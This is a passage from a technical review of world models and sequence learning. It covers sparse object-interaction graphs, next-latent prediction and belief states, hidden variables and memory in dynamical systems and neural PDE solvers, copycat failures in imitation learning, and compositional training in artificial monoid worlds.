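The approach also works without attention. In *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (Petri, Asprino and Gangemi, 2025), a state-space model learned the dynamics and causal structure of a simple environment at least as well as an equivalent transformer. *Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) treats the discovery of a changing graph as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward.

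Some papers on related models use the word "causal" more loosely. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns each object a causality score and reduces attention to low-scoring objects when the model chooses an action. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reuses this mechanism but describes the scores as "learned object-relevance weights rather than independently identified causal effects". SPARTAN's gates also may not identify causal effects when the data could involve a hidden cause or a stand-in for the true cause.

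### Recovering hidden properties from collisions

Baumgartner and colleagues, including Lei, prove when sparsity is enough to recover a system's hidden parameters, such as friction or elasticity, from its motion. An encoder reads a trajectory and outputs a few numbers, and a SPARTAN decoder reconstructs the trajectory from those numbers and the initial state.

Sparsity helps because a model that mixes parameters together needs more links. Suppose $\theta_0$ affects only $x_0$, and $\theta_1$ affects only $x_1$. A model could store $\tfrac12(\theta_0+\theta_1)$ and $\tfrac12(\theta_0-\theta_1)$ without losing information, but then $x_0$ and $x_1$ would each depend on both numbers, so the model would need four links instead of two.

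The theorem covers a learned model that reproduces every trajectory and uses no more links than the true system. Under some further conditions, such a model recovers each parameter separately, up to its label and scale of measurement, if

$$\bigcap_{a\in \text{Ch}(i)}\text{Pa}(a)=\{i\}\quad\text{for every parameter } i.$$

Here $\text{Ch}(i)$ is the set of quantities that parameter $i$ affects, and $\text{Pa}(a)$ is the set of parameters that affect quantity $a$. In words, no other parameter may affect every quantity that $i$ affects.

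Suppose each of the three balls has a hidden property that affects both balls in a collision. In a global graph, every property can affect every ball, so the intersection is always $\{1,2,3\}$ and the criterion fails. With local graphs, we can also intersect sets from different states. A collision between balls 1 and 2 narrows property 1 down to $\{1,2\}$, and a collision between balls 1 and 3 narrows it to $\{1,3\}$. Only property 1 is in both sets. We can isolate the other two properties in the same way, although no single collision is enough to isolate any of the three.

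The theorem's other conditions are restrictive. If the property is mass and the balls collide only with one another, doubling every mass doesn't change the motion, so only the mass ratios can be recovered. The theorem excludes this case by requiring different parameters to produce different trajectories. It also assumes a deterministic system whose next state depends only on the current state and the parameters. Because the true number of links is unknown beforehand, the practical method replaces the limit on links with a penalty, so the proof doesn't guarantee what a trained network will find. Baumgartner and colleagues report that, in tests on four simulated systems, their method separated the parameters where the baselines failed, and that full separation often required local graphs.

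### Objects separated in advance

In the two simulations, the simulator supplied an exact mask for each object, so SPARTAN didn't have to find the objects. A separate variational autoencoder compressed each masked image into a token. The traffic data already listed every vehicle's position, heading and velocity.

Ordinary video has no such masks. Methods such as slot attention learn to divide an image into objects, but their mistakes would carry over into the graph. If one token contained both touching balls, the model could represent their collision without a gate. Training the image encoder together with the sparsity penalty could make this worse, because the penalty is lowest when one token holds the whole scene and the graph has no links. Lei and co-authors suggest joint training as future work, which would need a safeguard against this.

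Even a correct graph shows only which objects interact, while the rule for the interaction remains in the network's weights. The graph would still help a researcher search for an equation, since a collision between two balls involves only two tokens. But each token in these simulations is 32 or 64 numbers from the autoencoder, and the researcher would first have to work out which combinations of them represent position and velocity.

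## Compressing the history into a state

The two-position limit on orbits and the gates between objects both withhold information from the model. An alternative is to let the model read everything, but train it to carry forward a compact state from which it could predict the future without looking back. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) does this with an extra training loss. The loss helped a lot on puzzles that need planning and hardly at all on ordinary language benchmarks. The paper's theorem guarantees that the state is sufficient for prediction, but not that it is small or represents forces.

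### Why next-token training doesn't require a state

Suppose every sequence consists of a random bit, a 0, and then the first bit again. At position 1, a transformer only has to predict the 0, so its final vector there needn't contain the bit. At position 2 it has to predict the bit, which attention can fetch from an earlier layer at position 1. The transformer can therefore make both predictions perfectly even if its final vector at position 1 contains no information about the third token. A recurrent network would have to keep the bit in its state, because it can't look back at earlier positions.

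What the vector at position 1 lacks is called a belief state, a summary $b_t$ of the history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does:

$$P(X_{t+1},\ldots,X_T\mid b_t)=P(X_{t+1},\ldots,X_T\mid X_1,\ldots,X_t).$$

In *The Belief State Transformer* (2024), Hu, Ahn and colleagues prove that a model need not form a belief state when trained on next-token prediction, or on multi-token prediction, where it predicts several future tokens at once. Predicting two tokens ahead would fix the example above, but would fail with a longer run of zeros. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues argue that multi-token prediction still pushes models toward belief states, which is compatible with the proof that it doesn't guarantee them.

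### Predicting the next hidden vector

Let $h_t$ be the transformer's final-layer vector at position $t$. Teoh and colleagues add a small network, the latent dynamics model, which predicts the next vector from the current one and the token that actually came next:

$$\hat h_{t+1}=h_t+f_\psi(h_t,X_{t+1}).$$

They train both networks together on

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{token}}+\lambda_h\,\ell\big(\mathrm{sg}[h_{t+1}],\hat h_{t+1}\big)+\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid \mathrm{sg}[h_{t+1}])\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat h_{t+1})\big).$$

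The first term is the usual next-token loss. The second measures the distance between the predicted and true vectors, where $\ell$ is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The third compares the token probabilities that the output layer computes from each vector. Training can also use rollouts of $d$ steps, in which the dynamics model receives the true tokens but its own predicted vectors.

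In the three-token example, the dynamics model has to predict $h_2$, which contains the bit, from $h_1$ and a 0. It can do this only if $h_1$ also contains the bit, so training makes $h_1$ store it.

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient, which makes training treat the target vector as fixed. Without it, training could also lower the loss by making the targets easier to predict. The extreme case is collapse, where every vector is the same. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, points out that a constant vector has zero latent loss but lets the model predict tokens only by their overall frequency. The next-token loss already rules out collapse, but the model could still halve all its vectors and double the output layer's weights. This would leave the token predictions unchanged and cut the latent loss from small errors to a quarter. The stop-gradient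 removes the direct reward for such changes. Teoh and colleagues found it essential for high accuracy on their puzzles and use no separate term against collapse.

### A sufficient state can still contain everything

By the theorem, $h_t$ is a belief state if, at every position, the output layer gives the true next-token probabilities and the dynamics model predicts the next vector exactly. The proof works backward from the end of the sequence. Intuitively, the output layer generates a token from $h_t$, the dynamics model computes $h_{t+1}$, and repeating these steps generates the rest of the sequence with the correct probabilities. One-step training is enough because both conditions involve only one step.

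Real training meets these conditions only approximately, and a small one-step error can grow. In Hong's example, the vector includes a randomly drifting component that the output layer ignores. The token predictions are perfect, but the expected squared error of a latent rollout grows in proportion to its length.

The theorem also doesn't make the state compact. The full history satisfies the definition of a belief state, and it can have a perfectly consistent update. If the tokens are bits, the rule

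$$h_{t+1}=\tfrac12(h_t+X_{t+1})$$

stores all of them in the binary digits of a single number. Starting from 0, the sequence 1, 0, 1 gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. A model of a planet could likewise keep a list of a hundred positions and update it by dropping the oldest and adding the newest. Any compression has to come from the vector's limited width and precision, and from how hard the update is for a small network to learn. Whether it happens is therefore a matter for experiment.

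### Compression in the taxi model

Teoh and colleagues trained 48-layer transformers on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan, from the dataset Vafa and colleagues published in 2024. They compared ordinary next-token training with three alternatives, each trained to look eight steps ahead. Unlike plain multi-token prediction, joint multi-token prediction predicts each later token given the ones in between.

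| Training | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours | Sequence compression | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 85.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 95.0% | 0.64 | 57.7 |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 87.0% | 0.32 | 215.8 |
| Next latent | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.71 | 52.7 |

Sequence compression measures how often a model continues two routes identically when they have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. A perfect map would score 1. The next-latent model still treats 29% of these pairs differently, compared with 35% for ordinary training. A model that always gave the same answer would also score 1, but that can't explain the results here because the routes are valid.

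Effective rank estimates how many directions the hidden vectors use. It divides each singular value of the matrix of vectors by the sum of the singular values to get shares $p_i$, then computes $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i)$. Ten equal shares give an effective rank of 10, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. Effective rank is a poor measure of how much information a model retains, so the threefold drop from ordinary training doesn't show that the model retains less. The binary number above has a rank of 1 and loses no information. Hong also proves that any invertible linear change to the vectors leaves the token predictions intact if the output layer changes to match. Stretching one direction far enough would therefore bring the effective rank close to 1 without removing any information.

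Sequence compression is better evidence, and it gives the next-latent model a modest lead. Multi-token prediction matched it on detours and nearly matched it on rank, so much of the improvement over ordinary training may come from looking further ahead. (All four detour scores are whole percentages, so the test may have used only about a hundred trips.)

### Puzzles and planning

The gains were larger on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Teoh and colleagues trained on 500,000 problems, tested on targets absent from training, and averaged the results of three runs. Models with ordinary training solved 33.1% of the problems, and the Belief State Transformer, which trains a second transformer to read the sequence backward, solved 42.3%.

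| Steps predicted ahead ($d$) | Multi-token | Joint multi-token | Next latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 49.4% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 57.3% | 55.0% | 58.7% |

Removing the third term of the loss reduced the next-latent score at $d=1$ from 54.8% to 50.7%, while removing the second reduced it to 38.2%. Predicting the vector itself therefore accounts for most of the gain. But with eight steps, multi-token prediction nearly matched next-latent prediction.

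The planning test uses a graph with several arms that meet at a centre. The model is given the edges, the centre and the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to that end. Only the first step is difficult, because each later node has just one continuation. During ordinary training the model is given the correct earlier nodes, so it can learn to look up the next edge without learning to choose the arm. With next-latent training, the model solved nearly 100% of the graphs in all three sizes, including one with seven arms of six nodes each, where the Belief State Transformer began to fail. The horizon was long enough to reach the end of the arm, so this result doesn't show that one-step training would be enough.

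### Ordinary language

Teoh and colleagues tested language modelling by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Average accuracy on multiple-choice and similar benchmarks was 58.82% with ordinary training, 58.79% with next-latent training at $d=1$, and 59.21% at $d=2$. Next-token prediction became slightly worse, with perplexity on the training distribution rising from 10.52 to 10.83 at $d=1$ and 10.88 at $d=2$. The other objectives raised perplexity more. On a corpus of simple stories, linear probes predicted words up to 20 tokens ahead more accurately from the next-latent model's vectors than from the other models', and were no less accurate on the next word.

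Later studies also found small gains. In *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The models scored 8.77% with ordinary training, 9.21% with multi-token prediction, 10.58% with next-latent prediction and 11.33% with the team's own method, which adds a second state that predicts several steps ahead at once. Several of these researchers, including Pearce and Tomar, also worked on the original next-latent prediction method.

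*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026), from a separate group, reports results for small models trained on 10 million words. In matched configurations, the latent loss added 0.83 percentage points on a grammar test, while changing the attention mechanism added about 2.5. With 100 million words, the gap in one comparison was 0.06 points, far smaller than the variation between training runs.

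### What changes at inference

One can discard the dynamics model after training, which leaves the transformer's architecture and the way it generates text unchanged. The transformer still keeps keys and values for the whole history and rereads them at every step, so its memory use grows with the history. Training has produced a vector that could serve as a state, but the transformer doesn't compute $h_{t+1}$ from $h_t$.

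Keeping the dynamics model makes generation faster. It drafts several tokens with little compute by stepping the state forward, and the full transformer checks them in a single pass. With the best draft length for each kind of text, this was 2.4 to 3.3 times as fast as ordinary generation. However, drafts become less accurate as they get longer. In Shi and colleagues' test on code, the next-latent drafts matched the full model's top-ranked token 92% of the time at the first position and 23% at the eighth.

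At $d=1$, Teoh and colleagues measured the same speed as for ordinary training. At $d=8$, training ran at a little over half that speed, because the dynamics model has to take its steps one after another.

### Networks with a fixed-size memory

A recurrent network must compress the history into a memory of fixed size, $m_{t+1}=f(m_t,x_{t+1})$, and can't read anything it has dropped. State-space models such as Mamba do the same with an update that is linear in the previous memory, which allows parallel training but limits what the update can compute.

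| Model | Memory during use | Steps that training must take in order | Update of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Grows with the sequence | Constant | None required |
| Transformer with next-latent loss | Grows with the sequence | $d$ extra steps | Nonlinear, in a separate network |
| State-space model | Fixed | Constant | Linear in the memory |
| Ordinary recurrent network | Fixed | Grows with the sequence | Nonlinear |

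A fixed-size memory doesn't guarantee a good state. In Vafa and colleagues' probe, recurrent and state-space models beat the transformer on the lattice but not consistently on Othello. Mamba did much better on the five-armed graphs after Teoh and colleagues added the next-latent loss, so its fixed-size memory had not been enough on its own.

In the most informative comparison, each token rearranges five objects and the model has to report the current arrangement. The state is small, with 60 possible arrangements, and the update is the same at every step. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 12 tokens, adding only one-step latent prediction to the ordinary loss, and tested it on sequences of 36. The transformer failed beyond 12 tokens, but the dynamics model, which received the transformer's vector for the first token and then ran alone as a recurrent network,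 was more than 95% accurate at 36. A two-layer transformer with ordinary training failed even when they trained it on sequences of 36.

So the local rule generalised where the model with access to the whole history did not, but that rule was in the dynamics model, which the standard procedure discards after training. The test extended only the length of the sequence. All 60 arrangements can occur within 12 steps, so the test is more like following a familiar orbit for longer than applying gravity at an unfamiliar distance.

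In *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026), Kumar and Isola use a transformer to train a recurrent network, which is the final model. The transformer encodes the past into a fixed-size memory, and a decoder has to predict the future from that memory and the later inputs. This bottleneck is stricter than Teoh and colleagues' loss because the decoder can't reread the history. The recurrent network then learns to turn each memory into the next one. To prevent collapse, Kumar and Isola add a loss term that pushes memories from different times apart.

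The method, including a final phase that trains the network on its own memories to correct drift, outperformed conventional recurrent training on all five kinds of synthetic task, but it didn't solve the harder problems that required recalling values by their keys. The results show a better way to train a fixed-size memory. They don't show that such a memory is better than attention, because the comparison excluded ordinary transformers and linear recurrent models.

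### A compact state needn't contain forces

A belief state with a consistent update gives a sequence a Markov order of one. For a lone planet, however, both the Newtonian and the Keplerian states have this property, since each can be calculated from the other. If $\Phi$ moves the position and velocity forward by one time step, and $c$ converts them into an ellipse and a place on it, the Keplerian state has the update

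$$\Psi=c\circ\Phi\circ c^{-1},$$

which converts back to position and velocity, takes the step, and converts again. Both states satisfy the definition of a belief state, so the theorem can't favour one over the other.

The latent loss might even favour the ellipse. Take the earlier planet at $(0.5,0)$ with velocity $(0,\sqrt3)$, and move it forward by 0.2 units of time:

| State | Now | One step later |
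|---|---|---|
| Newtonian: position and velocity | 0.50, 0, 0, 1.73 | 0.42, 0.33, −0.71, 1.49 |
| Keplerian: semi-major axis, two components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, time since perihelion | 1, 0.50, 0, 0 | 1, 0.50, 0, 0.20 |

All four Newtonian numbers change, by amounts that depend on the force. Three of the Keplerian numbers stay the same, and the fourth increases by 0.2 on every orbit until the planet returns to perihelion. The dynamics model starts from a copy of $h_t$, so it would not have to learn most of the Keplerian update. The output layer would also have to be able to decode the next position easily from the vector, which complicates the Keplerian case, and the loss depends on how the network scales each number. Still, nothing in the training favors the force.

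More varied data might lead the dynamics model to use the Newtonian state. If passing bodies sometimes pushed the planets, each brief push would change a planet's velocity but leave its position almost unchanged at that moment. The same push would generally change all four Keplerian numbers, so its effect would be simpler to model in the Newtonian state.

Teoh and colleagues introduce their method by citing Copernicus's sun-centred system, which replaced Ptolemy's more convoluted one, as an example of a compact model that generalises. That system had no law of force either. None of their experiments involves a physical system, and they acknowledge that they didn't study the structure of the learned representations. A direct test would be to add the latent loss to Liu and co-authors' orbit transformer, keep its full context of 100 positions, and repeat the probes. That model already represented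 the ellipse better than the force, and the latent loss probably wouldn't change that on undisturbed orbits.

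## When the latest observations are not enough

The orbit transformer could work from two positions because every star in its training data had the same mass. If the mass varies and nobody records it, two positions no longer determine the next one, and a model with a short context can't predict it reliably. The same problem arises whenever the latest observations leave out part of a system's state. Older observations can often supply the missing information, although in robotics a longer history has frequently made the results worse. Even a model that sees the complete state can learn every step in its training data without learning the rule that connects them, and more history doesn't solve that problem.

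### An orbit around a star of unknown mass

Suppose a planet was at $(0.98,-0.20)$ and is now at $(1,0)$, with $\Delta t=0.2$. The local update from the opening section predicts that its next position will have $x=0.98$ if the star has $GM=1$, and $x=0.94$ if it has $GM=2$. The network's input is the same in both cases, so with a context of two positions it can only predict some average over the stars it trained on.

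A third position solves the problem. Rearranging the update gives the acceleration at the middle position, and from that the mass:

$$a\approx\frac{r(t)-2r(t-\Delta t)+r(t-2\Delta t)}{\Delta t^2},\qquad GM\approx|a|\,|r(t-\Delta t)|^2.$$

For a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 with $GM=1$, this gives 0.997. The state now has five numbers, the four that describe the motion plus $GM$, and the Markov order rises from two to three.

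With noisy positions, three are far too few. If each coordinate has an independent error of size $\sigma$, the acceleration is wrong in each component by about

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{1^2+2^2+1^2}}{\Delta t^2}=\frac{\sigma\sqrt6}{\Delta t^2},$$

which is 0.6 for $\sigma=0.01$, against a true acceleration of 1. Using this estimate to predict the next position gives roughly $3r(t)-3r(t-\Delta t)+r(t-2\Delta t)$ along the line to the star, with an error of $\sqrt{19}\,\sigma=0.044$. Gravity itself bends the step by only 0.04. A network that ignored the third position and assumed a typical mass would do better, as long as its assumed $GM$ was within about 0.9 of the true one.

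Spreading the three positions out to intervals of 0.8 reduces the noise in the acceleration to 0.04, but the planet then turns through 46 degrees between observations and the formula gives a result 5% too low. Fitting the whole record works much better. On a circle, $GM=\omega^2r^3$, where $\omega$ is the angular speed. A hundred positions determine the radius to about $\sigma/\sqrt{100}=0.001$ and the angular speed even more precisely, so the error in $GM$ is about 0.003, or 200 times smaller than with three closely spaced positions. This is a Keplerian calculation, since it fits a shape and a period, but it produces the constant that a Newtonian update needs. A long context already gave better forecasts when every star had the same mass, and the case for it is stronger here.

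A longer record doesn't always add information in proportion to its length. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified attention model that learns a linear relationship from $\ell$ examples in its context. When successive examples resemble one another, they are worth only

$$\ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the variance of the noise relative to the signal, and $k_2$ is 1 for independent examples and larger for correlated ones. If the correlation between examples falls by a factor of $e$ every five steps, $k_2$ is about 4.9 for a hundred examples. They then count as about 20 if there is no noise, and as about 74 if the noise has ten times the variance of the signal. Orbits don't satisfy the assumptions behind this formula, but the pattern is similar, because the long record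 of the planet helps mainly by averaging out measurement errors.

### How a hidden variable creates memory

The mass of a star never changes, but most hidden variables do, and the visible ones often influence them. In the 1960s, the physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori worked out what this does to the equations for the visible part. The simplest example has a quantity $x$ that someone measures and a quantity $y$ that nobody does:

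$$\dot x=ax+by,\qquad \dot y=cx+dy.$$

Together, the two have no memory, because their present values determine how both will change. To find an equation for $x$ alone:

1. Treat the history of $x$ as known and solve the second equation for $y$, which gives $y(t)=e^{dt}y(0)+c\int_0^t e^{d(t-s)}x(s)\,ds$.
2. Substitute this into the first equation:

$$\dot x(t)=\underbrace{a\,x(t)}_{\text{present}}+\underbrace{bc\int_0^t e^{d(t-s)}x(s)\,ds}_{\text{memory}}+\underbrace{b\,e^{dt}y(0)}_{\text{unknown start}}.$$

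The past values of $x$ matter because they changed $y$, which now affects $x$. If $d=-1$, the influence of a past value shrinks by a factor of $e$ every unit of time, so a short history is nearly enough, but if $d=0$, the influence never shrinks. The last term depends on the hidden variable's starting value, which no equation in $x$ alone can supply.

### Rebuilding the state from delayed observations

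Even a memory that never fades may require only a short history. A weight on an idealised spring follows $\dot x=v$ and $\dot v=-x$. If the observer records only the position, the hidden velocity is $v(t)=v(0)-\int_0^t x(s)\,ds$, which depends on every earlier position equally. Yet two positions predict the next one exactly:

$$x(t+\Delta t)=2\cos(\Delta t)\,x(t)-x(t-\Delta t).$$

As with a planet around a star of known mass, the previous position stands in for the velocity.

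A theorem by Floris Takens generalises this. Suppose the possible states of a system form a smooth $d$-dimensional space, and an observer measures a single quantity at $m$ successive times. As *PhyxMamba* (2025) summarises the theorem, the $m$ measurements determine the full state if $m>2d$, for a generic (almost any) choice of quantity. The spring has a two-dimensional state, so the theorem guarantees that five positions are enough, although two will do. The theorem assumes exact measurements, and according to *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem* (2026), such results give no guidance on which quantity to observe or how to construct the list of delayed values. For the planet of unknown mass, for example, three closely spaced positions are enough in theory but nearly useless when the measurements are noisy.

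Transformers can learn this kind of reconstruction. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, trained single-layer transformers on systems with hidden variables, such as an oscillator whose velocity is not recorded. They conclude that, with a long enough context and wide enough vectors, attention combines delayed observations into a state and the MLP moves that state forward in time.

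In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) found that a transformer can also adapt how much history it uses to the system. They trained a two-layer transformer on one variable of one system, then had it forecast a different system without further training. The test systems had between 3 and 25 variables, of which the transformer saw only one. For each system, they looked for the Markov order at which a simple statistical predictor best matched the transformer's forecasts. The order rose in proportion to the dimension of the set of states that the full system settles into, which a fixed limit of two observations would have prevented.

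The transformer's rule for moving the state forward was still not Newtonian. Bao and colleagues argue that it estimated how often one reconstructed state had led to another earlier in the context, rather than rates of change. Such a rule is local in time because it needs only the reconstructed state, but it uses transition frequencies instead of a force law.

### Memory in neural solvers

Partial differential equations (PDEs) describe quantities that vary over both space and time, such as the velocity of a fluid. A neural solver learns to predict the next frame of these quantities. Earlier studies found that solvers work best when given only the current frame. In *On the Benefits of Memory for Modeling Time-Dependent PDEs* (2024), Buitrago Ruiz, Marwah and colleagues argue that this holds only when the frame shows nearly the whole state. A coarse grid can't show ripples shorter than two grid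 spacings, but these ripples later affect the part of the state that the grid does show, just as $y$ affects $x$ above.

The first model was a standard solver, the Factorized Fourier Neural Operator, which breaks the field into waves and learns how the waves change. The second added one layer of a state-space model to this solver as a compressed memory of all earlier frames. The third received the latest four frames directly. The main test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which is chaotic and produces finer ripples at lower viscosity. The table gives the error relative to the size of the solution, for this equation at a viscosity of 0.1 and for Burgers' equation.

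| Equation and grid points | Current frame | Latest four frames | Compressed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 32 | 0.446 | 0.308 | 0.108 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 64 | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.011 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 128 | 0.004 | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| Burgers', 32 | 0.207 | 0.099 | 0.053 |
| Burgers', 64 | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.037 |
| Burgers', 128 | 0.099 | 0.028 | 0.030 |

On the coarsest grid, memory reduced the error fourfold in the first equation, and sixfold at a viscosity of 0.125. Extra size didn't make up for missing memory, since a memoryless solver with eight times as many parameters still had an error of 0.346. The resolution below which memory helped a lot also depended on the ripples, falling from about 76 grid points at the lowest viscosity to 52 at the highest.

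On the finest grid, the compressed memory did not help with the first equation, and using four raw frames instead of one made the error 13 times larger. Extra history therefore hurts accuracy when it adds no information, though compressing it largely avoided this problem. In Burgers' equation, memory still cut the error by more than two thirds at 128 points, probably because the steep fronts contain detail too fine for even this grid.

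Each forecast started from a single frame, so the memory held the model's own predictions and no new measurements. It could still help the model estimate which hidden ripples had formed since the start, as the memory term in the equation for $x$ does. Memory can't recover ripples that were already present at the start, which correspond to the last term.

Measurement noise had a similar effect to a coarse grid. Buitrago Ruiz and colleagues added noise to the inputs of solvers for two-dimensional fluid flow, and above a certain noise level the memoryless solver's error was about 50% higher than that of the solver with memory. They also prove that in one linear PDE, leaving out the memory term can change the solution by an arbitrarily large amount. The experiments are better evidence than this proof, because the PDE describes diffusion running backwards, where finer ripples grow faster without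 limit, and so is a poor guide to real fluids.

### When a longer history teaches the wrong rule

In imitation learning, a program called a policy learns to act as an expert would, for instance from recordings of a human driver. For years, giving the policy a history of camera images instead of a single one often made it perform worse, even though the driver's decisions depend on things a single image doesn't show, such as the speed of the car ahead.

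de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explained the problem with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the light learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well but is useless on the road. A history of images can work like the light, because it reveals what the driver was just doing. In an earlier driving simulation that de Haan and colleagues cite, the policy with access to the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the policy without history.

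In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues called the most common form the copycat problem. Suppose a car waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the recording at every moment except when the driver starts to move, but a car controlled by that policy would never start. Wen and colleagues found the problem in six simulated robots whose policies received only two observations. In each case, the policy's next action was easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's was. They trained the network to discard information about the previous action unless it helped predict the next one. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) instead presents a network designed so that it cannot base its choice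 on the previous action.

A rule can be local in time without being causal. Repeating the last action is about as local as a rule can be, and two observations were enough to learn it. This particular mistake wasn't a risk for the orbit transformer because its predictions don't affect how the planets move, whereas a policy's errors change its next observations.

More recent policies, which use diffusion to generate a sequence of actions, may instead use the past too little. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that these policies' actions were 10 to 100 times less predictable from the previous action than an expert's. They took this as evidence of underuse, although jerky movement would also make actions hard to predict. They then trained the policies to reconstruct their past actions along with the future ones, almost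 the reverse of the 2020 remedy. On four real robot tasks that require memory, the retrained policies had an average success rate of 70%, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies given the history without the extra training almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations by skilled operators cover very few of the histories a robot will encounter after its own mistakes. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password, and the researchers trained its network to report how many buttons it had pressed. The network's counts became more accurate on unseen expert recordings, but the robot's success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

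Their alternative gives the policy the current image and a few key moments, such as the opening of a drawer, which a vision-language model picks out of the history. Over four real tasks, the average success rates were 14.4% with the current image only, 12.8% with the plain history, 31.8% with past-action prediction and 53.6% with key moments. Some of the percentages suggest few trials, so the gaps on individual tasks may be unreliable. On a mug-swapping task, the plain history caught up once there were enough demonstrations, which supports the explanation that the policy lacked data and the history itself was harmless. People also have to specify which events matter for each task, so they supply part of the state themselves.

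*MOON* (2026) tests when history helps or harms agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. The test stopped agents partway, then let them continue from the same place with their visual history either intact or erased. Keeping the full history raised the success rate by 27.7 percentage points when an agent was on the correct route, but lowered it when the agent had already strayed.

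Other recent systems store a chosen summary of the past. *MEM* (2026) keeps recent video and a written record of older events, while *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) maintains only the state the current task requires. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) uses the robot's own past actions, information that the earlier remedies tried to suppress, to work out how far a task has progressed. *Workspace Models* (2026) still gives copycat behaviour and the need for large amounts of data as reasons not to feed a policy its full history.

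### Learning every step but not the rule

Sometimes a model has the complete state and still learns too little. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested this in artificial worlds of 1,024 numbered states. They call these monoid worlds, after the mathematical term for a set of actions that one can carry out in sequence. The inverse world has two actions, L and R. L takes each state to another one chosen at random, and R always undoes L. If L leads from state 2 to state 1, then R leads from 1 back to 2.

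The researchers held out 5% of the transitions, choosing only ones that could be deduced from the remaining data and the rule. The models trained on paths of two transitions, such as "start at 7, L, arrive at 30, R, arrive at 7", and were never given the rule itself. In next-state training, the model receives the middle state, 30, before it predicts the last one. Compositional training uses the same paths but gives the model only the start and the actions, so it has to compute the middle state internally. Both methods also train the model to predict the first step.

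With next-state training, transformers learned every transition in the training data and got almost none of the held-out ones right. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training didn't help. With compositional training, they got at least 93% of the held-out transitions right. Accuracy averaged 96% across transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models in three kinds of world: inverse worlds, worlds where the order of two actions doesn't matter, and worlds where one action equals two others in sequence.

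The likely reason is that next-state training never requires the model to connect L with R. The model can reach zero training error by storing each transition as a separate fact. When the middle state is hidden, the model has to combine L and R, and the result is always the starting state. Learning that R undoes L is then easier than memorising every pair. Even so, transformers learned the rule late, getting all the training transitions right after 1,200 steps but needing 16,000 to get half of the held-out ones right.

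Compositional training didn't work for periodic rules, where repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start. Accuracy stayed at chance even when the training paths were long enough to contain full loops, and Detkov and Thomson don't identify the cause. Where compositional training did work, accuracy fell as the model had to make more inferences. In the worlds where order doesn't matter, transformers trained on two-action paths got 95% of held-out transitions right when these followed directly from the data. The figure fell to 49% when the model first had to infer another held-out transition, and to 15% when it needed two rounds of such inference. Training on four-action paths raised the 49% to 95%.

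These worlds have a Markov order of one, and the next-state models predicted the familiar transitions perfectly. Complete information about the present and accurate one-step predictions are therefore not enough for a model to learn a rule that covers the whole world. This result doesn't carry over directly to planets, because the numbered states have no natural order, so a model can't estimate what happens in one state from what happens in similar ones. With continuous coordinates, a network can at least interpolate a smooth force between nearby positions. The original orbit model was closer to these worlds, because its 7,000 bins started out as unrelated tokens.

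Compositional training also withholds information, but it removes the latest states and keeps the oldest, the reverse of the two-position limit. For orbits, hiding the latest positions might even favour a Keplerian model, which can directly compute a position several steps ahead.

Detkov and Thomson found similar results with images and text. In a simulated room, models had to predict the view after a move. Some held-out moves could be inferred because the order of two steps doesn't matter. On these, accuracy was 51% with next-image training and 93% with compositional training. For text, they fine-tuned language models on sentences about renamed people from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" could almost never name a held-out grandparent. When the sentences left out the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's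 parent is Vera", accuracy was 73%. Some of these sentences gave the answer in other words. In an artificial world, removing paths that did this lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%.

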